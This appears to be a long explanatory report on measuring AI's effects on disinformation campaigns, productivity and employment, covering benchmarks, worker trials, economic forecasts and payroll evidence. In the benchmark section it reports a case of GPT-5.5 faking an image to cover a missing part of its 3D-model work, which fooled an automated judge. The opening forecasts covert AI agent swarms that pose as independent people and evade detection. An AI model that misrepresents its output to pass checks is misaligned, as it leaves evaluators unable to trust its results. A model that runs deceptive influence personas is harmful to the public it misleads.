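
Some researchers think the record so far is a poor guide because it comes from people using AI as a writing tool. In a 2026 paper in *Science* on malicious AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues describe a different kind of campaign. AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one, would run large numbers of accounts with lasting identities. The agents would join online communities, coordinate with one another, adjust to people's responses and make it look as if many independent people agreed.

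This directly challenges the argument from demand. A swarm would not need readers who were looking for false stories, because people also take their views from what their neighbours seem to think. It could build its own audience through months of ordinary conversation, which would lower the cost of distribution. The campaign would also be harder to detect because each agent would behave differently.

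So far this is a forecast, and the known campaigns are far less sophisticated. One network in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social networks automatically, but it still relied on human operators, who had to write work reports. A swarm would also need thousands of accounts that platforms failed to detect. The eight-week experiment on covert persuasion by a chatbot found a small effect, though that chatbot worked alone rather than as part of a swarm.

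The other possibility is that successful campaigns already exist and nobody has noticed them. Suppose ten clumsy campaigns each reach 1,000 people and ten skilful ones each reach 100,000, and that investigators catch nine of the clumsy ones but only two of the skilful ones. The 11 known campaigns would have reached 209,000 people, an average of 19,000 each. The average for all 20 would be 50,500, and investigators would have missed about four-fifths of the total reach.

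The figures are invented, but the bias they illustrate is real, because incompetent campaigns are more likely to be caught. Linvill says the Russians helped to expose themselves by writing their progress reports with ChatGPT. But a false story that millions of people share attracts fact-checkers and official denials, even if nobody discovers who started it. Hidden campaigns could plausibly have an important effect together, but a single one that changed a national debate would probably leave visible traces.

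### What a small visible effect proves

A modest record is compatible with several explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts were wrong | Propagandists who use AI reach few more people than those who don't | Cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes in 2024, and the Iranian articles drew little response |
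| Safeguards worked | Campaigns do better with models that have weaker safeguards | OpenAI has banned many accounts, but some operators returned or used several models |
| Measurement is weak | Independent searches find campaigns that developers missed | Outside researchers linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516 |
| It is too early to tell | Reach grows as models improve | OpenAI's top score was 2 in May 2024 and 5 in October 2026 |

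Safeguards probably explain the least. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that models were still producing fake election images that October. Propagandists could also use open-weight models.

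The simplest reading of 2024 is that forecasters were right about what models could write and that propagandists would use them, but overestimated how much difference this would make. That reading is less safe for 2026 and beyond. There are only two higher scores, too few to establish a trend, and the higher of the two belongs to a campaign that relied mostly on people.

Comparing campaigns that use open-weight models with similar campaigns that depend on ChatGPT could provide better evidence, because no developer can refuse the open-weight campaigns' requests or close their accounts. If those campaigns reach no more people, something other than safeguards is holding propagandists back.

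Investigators could also estimate how many campaigns they miss, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a platform finds 12 campaigns, an outside team working separately finds ten, and four appear on both lists. The platform has found four of the team's ten, or 40%, so its 12 are probably about 40% of all campaigns, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists contain 18 different campaigns, so about 12 remain undiscovered. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to find the same clumsy campaigns, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

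Only the platforms have the records needed to measure the effect on voters. X could help researchers survey people who saw the Talarico video and similar people who did not. The comparison would be imperfect because people who see political videos differ from those who don't, but it would be more informative than a count of views. All of this requires companies, governments and researchers to share what they know, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening before the midterms.

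## How can effects on jobs and productivity be estimated before release?

Estimates of effects on work, like forecasts of disinformation, are weakest on how people will respond, which is harder to study in advance than what a model can do. Researchers rate tasks by how much a model could help with them, test models on paid work, run experiments with workers, and make forecasts, and these methods tend to produce different kinds of errors.

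### Exposure scores

An exposure score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could speed up substantially. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published the best-known scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They started with a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 then separately labelled the tasks, or the activities that make them up.

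| Label | Meaning | Possible example for a translator |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality | Interpreting in person at a hospital |
| E1 | A chat model alone could at least halve the time at the same quality | Drafting a translation of a routine letter |
| E2 | The model alone could not, but software built on it could | Checking a manual against a client's own glossary |

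Suppose a translator's job has 20 equally important tasks, of which four are E1, eight are E2 and eight are E0. Eloundou and colleagues would calculate three scores for the job.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 4 ÷ 20 | 0.20 |
| E1 + 0.5 × E2 | (4 + 4) ÷ 20 | 0.40 |
| E1 + E2 | (4 + 8) ÷ 20 | 0.60 |

The lowest score counts only what people can do with the model itself. The highest also counts what they could do if someone built all the extra software, and the middle one counts those additional uses at half weight because building the software takes more investment.

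The result depends heavily on the measure used. For the same technology, the share of US workers with at least half their tasks exposed was about 3% on the lowest measure, 19% on the middle one and 49% on the highest.

The labels are also less reliable than they look. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time about whether a task was E1. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would have agreed about 75% of the time. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. The scores also take little account of how much each task matters to a job, which is why barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

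Exposure scores do not forecast job losses, though people often read them that way. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish between tasks where a model helps a worker and tasks where it replaces one, and they did not predict how quickly the technology would be adopted. A score of 0.60 for translators is therefore consistent with either higher earnings or a loss of work.

Exposure scores also go out of date. In 2023, occupations that relied heavily on science and critical thinking scored lower than others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes models that, before their release, solved two open problems in black hole physics. An assessor who reused the 2023 labels for such a model would miss much of what it can do.

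### Tests on paid work

Researchers can give a model work tasks and judge the results, instead of asking raters to imagine what it could do. Two tests do this. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test, which covers mainly office work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects, many of them in design, video and audio.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
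|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Origin of the work | Professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs | Mostly past projects bought from freelancers |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for graders | Which of these unlabelled pieces of work is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this? |
| Best score in the original paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
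| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

For GDPval, OpenAI picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Others from the same occupation compared the model's work with a person's, often spending more than an hour on each comparison. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model won or tied.

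The Remote Labor Index collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept those it could package and grade. Three evaluators compared each AI attempt with the freelancer's work, and the majority vote decided the result. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, though agreement is easy when nearly every attempt fails. Many failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

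In February 2026 the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of GDPval comparisons but completed only 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the gap partly to the length of those projects and partly to models' weakness with images, video and sound. The second explanation is better, because models did no worse on the long projects when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped them by how long they had taken people. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which models handle well, so GDPval is probably the better guide for a translation firm and the Remote Labor Index for an animation studio.

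Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026 and that its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Some of the improvement came from better testing conditions. The original budget was $30 of computing per project (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*), while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second AI that criticised its drafts. An assessor who provides too little computing, time or feedback will underestimate the model.

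Using automated graders instead of people saves money but can overstate a new model's performance. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human verdicts on older models but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, when people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are poor at operating such software. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between versions.

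Later GDPval results mostly rank models against one another. In *GDPval-AA v2.1*, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, an AI compares models' answers with each other and not with human work. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, nine ahead of the next model. A 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one that the higher-ranked model's answer is preferred, so a nine-point lead means the leader wins only slightly more than half the time. A ranking like this cannot show whether either model is better than a professional.

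Both tests give the model the files it needs and a clear description of the job. Real clients are vaguer, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Both tests also leave out work that depends on talking to people. The research group Epoch AI tried to get closer to an ordinary job by testing models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements, but a person may still need to redo work that is two-thirds right. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a test of six models the next month, including Fable 5.2, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

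The value of a success rate therefore depends on what happens to the failures. Suppose that checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and that a person redoes every failed attempt from scratch:

expected hours = 1 + (1 − success rate) × hours without AI

| Test and score | Hours without AI | Expected hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 47.6% | 7 | 4.7 | 33% |
| GDPval, 74% | 7 | 2.8 | 60% |
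| Remote Labor Index, 2.5% | 29 | 29.3 | −1% |
| Remote Labor Index, 15.8% | 29 | 25.4 | 12% |
| Remote Labor Index, 41.3% | 29 | 18.0 | 38% |

On these assumptions, trying the best AI on a freelance project took slightly more time than it saved in October 2025, but saved more than a third of the work a year later. The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure, which favours the AI, and that failed attempts are worthless, which counts against it. The 41.3% figure for these projects can't be read as 41.3% of jobs, because most jobs include tasks that nobody could package for a freelancer.

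### Experiments with workers

Researchers can also measure how much time a model saves by randomly assigning who gets it, or which tasks each person does with it. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial of this kind, which tested GitHub Copilot, the coding tool built on Codex. Programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. Everyone did the same small task from scratch, which made the comparison clean but is unlike most programmers' daily work.

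In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the effect of AI tools in conditions closer to a normal working day. The researchers recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on established projects that they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

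| For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers expected AI to make them faster, but it made them slower. Expert forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving in time and machine-learning researchers 38%. Even after the trial, the programmers believed AI had saved them time. An AI developer that asks its early customers how many hours they save may therefore hear that its product saves time when it actually slows them down.

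The results of the two trials are compatible. A model can write a standard web server from scratch, but in a large old project it has to follow conventions that the project's developers know and may never have written down. Exposure scores would not have shown this difference, since raters considered programming among the most exposed kinds of work.

A trial of sixteen programmers using tools from early 2025 cannot establish how AI affects programmers today. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the real time saving was probably larger, called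 the data unreliable and decided to redesign the experiment.

Researchers can more easily recruit a comparison group for a trial before a model is released, because nobody depends on the model yet and people are still willing to do without it. The comparison group would keep its existing AI tools.

### Forecasts

Economists combine results like these with assumptions about how fast firms will adopt the technology. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, using a timeline based on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing. If firms adopt AI faster than they adopted the web, the estimate will be too low, other things being equal.

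Forecasts differ widely, partly because they measure different things. MIT Sloan lists several, including Goldman Sachs's forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. McKinsey put the eventual gain at $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. The International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs is closer to an exposure score than to a forecast of growth or unemployment.

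Other forecasters extrapolate from trends in benchmark scores. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. One more doubling would take it to about 83%, and it could not double again because the maximum is 100%. The trend is good evidence that models are improving fast, but it doesn't show how employers will respond. Hinchcliffe, who expects a severe shock to office work, also cautions against projecting the trend to 2030.

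A developer cannot wait ten years to find out which forecaster was right. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check, but the economists who tried to predict the result of METR's single, well-defined experiment only a few months ahead still got the direction wrong. This is a reason to be suspicious of a precise figure for 2035.

### From tasks to the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made an influential forecast whose workings are unusually easy to follow. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. His method rests on Hulten's theorem. If something gets cheaper to do, productivity across the economy rises by roughly the saving multiplied by the share of the economy that it affects:

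productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu took the share of tasks from exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues' work implied that about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed, and other research suggested that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. He took the saving from early trials with workers, which suggested that AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total costs was 14.4%. The result is 4.6% × 14.4%, or about 0.66% over ten years.

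He lowered even this figure, to 0.53%, because the trials had used tasks that are easy for a model to learn. The effect on GDP would be somewhat larger, since firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at 1.1% to 1.6%.

The arithmetic is hard to fault, so most of the argument is about the two inputs. The table varies both inputs, and its last row uses the share of all tasks that human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* labelled E1 or E2.

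| Share of tasks affected | 14.4% saving | 30% saving | 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 47% | 6.8% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

All nine results come from the same formula, but the largest is about 35 times the smallest. Acemoglu's inputs describe the models of 2023 and earlier, and the 23% came from a study of computer vision, not language models. His estimate for the share of tasks now looks low because scores on paid work have risen so much since then. His estimate for the saving is harder to judge, because METR's trial shows that the benefit in a real job can fall far short of what people expect.

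Some critics object to the formula as well as the inputs. Acemoglu's estimate covers savings on tasks people already do, but a technology can also create new tasks, such as web design, which did not exist in 1985. If cheap translation allowed small museums to publish every label in 30 languages, much of the benefit would come from work that nobody had previously paid for. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter, but says nobody yet knows what they will be. He adds that some may be harmful, such as designing systems for online manipulation. Harmful work of this kind would also raise measured output.

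Faster research is a more serious challenge to Acemoglu's estimate, because its effects compound. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947. If AI made scientists and engineers effective enough to raise that rate to 2.5%, the economy would be about 5% more productive after ten years than it would otherwise have been. That is nearly eight times the gain Acemoglu estimated, and the gap would keep widening. He deliberately left this effect out of his calculation. The omission is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2024, because models can solve open problems in physics, though a discovery can take many years to reach a factory.

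Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes. If costs across the economy fell by 23.5%, as in the bottom right of the table, the same resources would produce 1 ÷ 0.765 = 1.31 times as much, a gain of 31% rather than the 23.5% the theorem gives. This error grows as automation nears completion. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably be able to learn tomorrow's as well. A calculator, by contrast, could not learn the new jobs of the clerks it replaced. If they are right, new tasks would still add to output but would no longer guarantee work for people.

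Bottlenecks, by contrast, can make the formula overstate the gain. Many tasks depend on others, so speeding up one may achieve little. A model might translate a contract in a minute, but if a lawyer then takes a week to approve it, the client gets it only slightly sooner. The formula would still count the translator's saved hours as a gain, even if the translator spent them waiting.

The formula is most useful for small improvements to existing work, which Acemoglu expected from AI over ten years. It is unsuitable for anyone who expects AI to do most remote work or much scientific research within that time.

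### Why higher productivity can create jobs or destroy them

None of these productivity figures gives the number of jobs, which also depends on prices and how customers respond to them. In the translation firm example, the new model raises the daily output of each of the ten translators from 3,000 words to 5,000. Without the model, the firm sells 30,000 words a day at 10 cents each and takes in $3,000, or $300 per translator. Assuming wages are the firm's only cost, the cost of a word falls to 6 cents with the model.

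| What happens next | Price per word | Words sold per day | Customers' total spending | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its price and takes the saving as profit | 10 cents | 30,000 | $3,000 | 6 |
| It cuts the price and orders rise by 20% | 6 cents | 36,000 | $2,160 | 7.2 |
| It cuts the price and orders rise by 67% | 6 cents | 50,000 | $3,000 | 10 |
| It cuts the price and orders rise by 150% | 6 cents | 75,000 | $4,500 | 15 |

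When competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to customers, the firm hires if they respond to the lower price by spending more on translation than before, and lays people off if they spend less. Economists call the strength of customers' response to price the price elasticity of demand. A business that has been translating only its most important documents may order far more at 6 cents, while a court that needs 40 judgments translated a month will not order more.

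The last row also assumes that a translator still works on every word. If customers order 75,000 words but accept the model's raw output for 80% of them, only 15,000 words need a translator, and three people can handle those. Seven of the ten jobs are then lost even though demand has grown by 150%. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a model's work is good enough to use unchecked, as well as how much time it saves an expert.

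The best evidence before release of how much demand will rise when prices fall is how customers responded to earlier price cuts, such as when free translation software appeared. Those responses may be a poor guide if the customers who wanted cheap translation already have it.

### What developers do before release

Developers could use all four methods on an unreleased model, at least in a limited form, but they have mostly used the ones that don't require workers.

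| Method | Can it be used before release? | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Yes, if raters know what the model can do | OpenAI researchers labelled tasks with an early GPT-4 and published within days of its launch |
| Tests on paid work | Yes | OpenAI built GDPval, and Anthropic has used both tests for new models |
| Trials with workers | Yes, with invited workers and several weeks | The Copilot and METR trials studied tools that people were already using |
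| Economic forecasts | Yes, but they rarely concern one model | Mostly left to outside economists |

Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 tested before its launch. Anthropic also published Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index when it announced the model. Companies have a commercial reason to run these tests, since a high score helps sell the model to employers. Freelancers can take the same score as a warning, but they see it no earlier than their clients do.

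Cost is not much of an obstacle. The Remote Labor Index uses 230 of its projects for scoring, so at $150 each the computing for a full run would cost at most $34,500. Three evaluators who each spend about 11 minutes on every project would need roughly 130 hours in total. A large developer could finish the evaluation in a week or two.

A trial with workers takes longer, and OpenAI's research plan for Codex proposed trials mainly for models already in use. But developers already give outside testers early access so they can look for dangerous capabilities. Developers could give 50 translators the same access, randomly choose which jobs the translators do with the new model, and have clients judge the results. This would show how much faster the translators work with the model and how often clients would have accepted its draft without a translator's help.

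## How are effects on work tracked after release, and what do they show?

Once a model is in wide use, researchers can count jobs instead of guessing how employers will respond. They still have to work out which changes AI caused, because interest rates, the pandemic and remote work have also affected hiring since 2020. By late 2026, US data showed no general loss of jobs, but employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen well behind that of other young workers.

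### Where the evidence comes from

Developers' logs are the most direct record of what people do with a model. For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude sort anonymised conversations by the tasks in the US government's database of occupations, which researchers also use to calculate exposure scores. Claude classes a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task, and as augmentation if the user works on it with Claude's help. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of businesses' use through its programming interface was automation, compared with about 50% in the Claude app. Anthropic (2026) has since added measures of how complex the tasks are, how much freedom Claude has and how often it succeeds.

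The labels don't show whether anyone lost work. A request for Claude to draft a routine letter counts as automation whether it comes from a translator or from a client who has stopped paying her. Anthropic (2026) began surveying users in April about how AI was changing their work, but a survey of users can easily miss people who lost work because someone else started using AI. The logs also cover only one company's customers. OpenAI has studied ChatGPT conversations in a similar way and found in 2025 that most messages on its consumer plans were unrelated to work.

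Payroll records show who has a job each month. The best-known study uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Household surveys represent the whole population better, but they include too few young people in any one occupation to give reliable monthly figures. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but the answers don't distinguish a firm that has replaced half its staff from one that occasionally uses AI to edit an email. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give.

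Suppose the translation firm adopts a new model and goes from ten translators to six over two years by not replacing the people who leave.

| Source | What it would probably record |
|---|---|
| Developer's logs | More translation requests, but not the four lost jobs |
| Payroll records | Four fewer employees, if the sample includes so small a firm |
| Household survey | Nothing, because it reaches so few translators |
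| Business survey | One more firm that uses AI |
| Count of announced layoffs | Nothing, because the firm laid nobody off |

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most influential evidence that AI is already affecting jobs appeared in August 2025. A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* with payroll data up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure score, divided them into fifths, and tracked employment in each fifth from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

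By June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The 2025 paper's widely quoted figure of 13% was adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so comparing it with the 19% overstates how much the gap has grown.

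Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University examined how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. They expected to find fewer people in the jobs at greatest risk if AI was automating work on a large scale. Writing for Brookings, they described a broadly stable labour market. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* (2026) reports that the lab still found only a modest effect in June 2026, and that people from highly exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer.

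The two findings are compatible because young workers are a small part of the workforce. Of every 1,000 workers in the payroll sample in November 2022, fewer than 100 were aged 22 to 25. About 57% of those, or at most 57 people, worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall would reduce that number to 51, while 10% growth would have raised it to 63, so the shortfall is 12 jobs in 1,000. A change of about 1% in the mix of occupations is easy to miss in national statistics, even though it is serious for people leaving college.

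Estimates of the shortfall differ widely, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll sample, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points and could have been zero. The two sources gave similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differed most for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed jobs growing faster. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but young people may also have found similar jobs at firms outside the payroll sample.

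Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (*Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, 2026) found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on total unemployment slight. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that studies in both the US and the UK have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs since 2022. The direction of the change is therefore fairly well established, but the 19% figure is better read as a result for one large group of firms than as a national estimate.

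### Separating AI from other causes

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in jobs exposed to AI, even if AI had no effect.

Over-hiring is the easier explanation to test. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations from the data, the shortfall barely changed. When they then removed all technology firms, it was only slightly smaller.

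To test the other explanations, they compared occupations that were alike in one respect but differed in exposure to AI. If rising interest rates were the cause, for example, young workers' employment should have changed by similar amounts in exposed and unexposed occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

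| What the comparison takes into account | Gap, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| How common remote work is | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect on office work. But the gap kept growing after rates stabilised and began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates caused it.

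Education is a more serious rival explanation. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, from about 18 points to about 9, and the range around the smaller estimate includes zero. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have noticed. But AI may also harm graduates' job prospects in particular, since language models are especially good at the kind of written knowledge colleges teach. In that case, the comparison would hide part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which is reasonable as long as readers remember that neither is a measured effect of AI.

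Exposed occupations had also been declining relative to the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. Their lead grew by about 13 points early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, but fell by about 30 points after mid-2020. It was back to its 2018 and 2019 level around the time ChatGPT launched, then fell about 17 points further. If the pandemic boom had simply been wearing off, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

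The dispute over remote work is harder to settle. One study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI, perhaps because managers are reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed its method as closely as they could with payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted fewer young hires, so the results seem to depend as much on the data used as on the explanation being tested.

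Employment of young people fell most in occupations where, according to Anthropic's logs, people used Claude mainly for automation. It did not fall in the same way where they used it mainly for help. A rise in interest rates would not produce that pattern. Employment of exposed young workers also fell most steeply in the states that used Claude most. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but it does not show how much of the shortfall AI caused.

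### Did exposure scores identify the right workers?

Exposure scores roughly predicted which occupations would employ more people at the start of their careers. Young people's employment grew in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed fifth and about 30% in the most exposed fifth. A careers adviser who relied on the scores would have done better than chance, but would have warned students away from many occupations where young people's employment then grew.

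The exposure scores did little to predict employment among experienced workers. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%, much the same as in other jobs. The scores rate tasks without accounting for who does them. A firm may give routine letters to a beginner and difficult clients to a translator with 20 years' experience, but both have the same score.

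Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures of exposure to AI, including two that predate ChatGPT (from 2018 and 2021), and found a similar pattern each time. However, these results are not independent, because every measure gives high scores to office work that requires a degree. All of the measures would appear accurate even if something other than AI had hurt young graduates.

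When Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered automation, augmentation and total use together, only automation was clearly associated with falling employment among young people. The split between automation and augmentation can't be known before people use the model, but a developer could measure it among its first business customers during a staged release. This would provide an early measurement of the best predictor found so far.

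### The US labour market in late 2026

US unemployment was a historically low 4.0% in November 2026, but employers had nearly stopped adding jobs. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Economists had been describing a "low hire, low fire" labour market since at least 2025. Such a market is hardest on young people because they do not have a job to keep.

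The Census Bureau's survey found that a quarter of US business establishments used AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. Use is spreading faster than its effect on profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. Profits are an imperfect guide to AI's effect on jobs, since competition may lead firms to pass their savings on to customers, as in the example of the translation firm that cuts its prices.

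Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count excludes hiring freezes and unfilled posts, which the payroll data suggest account for most of the change. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate that AI was reducing net employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, roughly double the average number of announced layoffs.

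Monthly counts of layoffs blamed on AI are also extremely unstable. Employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. In November, AI was "back in a big way", a Challenger executive told Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. AI's total for the year reached 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts. By the end of October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common reason, with 130,531 cuts. AI's total was therefore below that, and November must have added more than 11,800 cuts, more than nine times October's count. AI's ability to replace workers cannot have grown that much in a month. Such jumps mostly reflect when a few large companies announce layoffs and how they choose to explain them.

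AI is also creating jobs, though mostly for different people. Goldman estimated that employment in construction related to data centres had risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. This is more than the 208,000 layoffs, but the difference is not a net gain in jobs, because the construction figure estimates how many more people were employed at one time, while the layoff figure is a total of announcements over three and a half years. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off copywriters can retrain as electricians in time to benefit.

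Low unemployment may also be a poor guide to future job losses. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until economic downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If firms do the same with AI, few of these layoffs will show up in the data until a recession begins, when it will be hardest to tell which ones AI caused. Those laid off may include many older workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over have been hit hardest, taking about five weeks longer to find a new job. Experienced workers still seem less likely to lose out overall, consistent with the payroll data, but those who do lose a job have more trouble replacing it.

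### Making employers report AI's effects

Legislators have tried to get better information by asking employers directly. In March 2025 New York's labour department began asking larger employers, in the notices they must file before mass layoffs, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers that answer yes must also name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and the National Law Review reports that none blamed AI or automation.

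Over much of the same period, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts. The reasons companies give for cutting jobs depend partly on public relations. Companies may exaggerate AI's role to investors, who might rather hear about automation than weak sales. They may also play it down on a government form that could lead to questions from regulators or unions.

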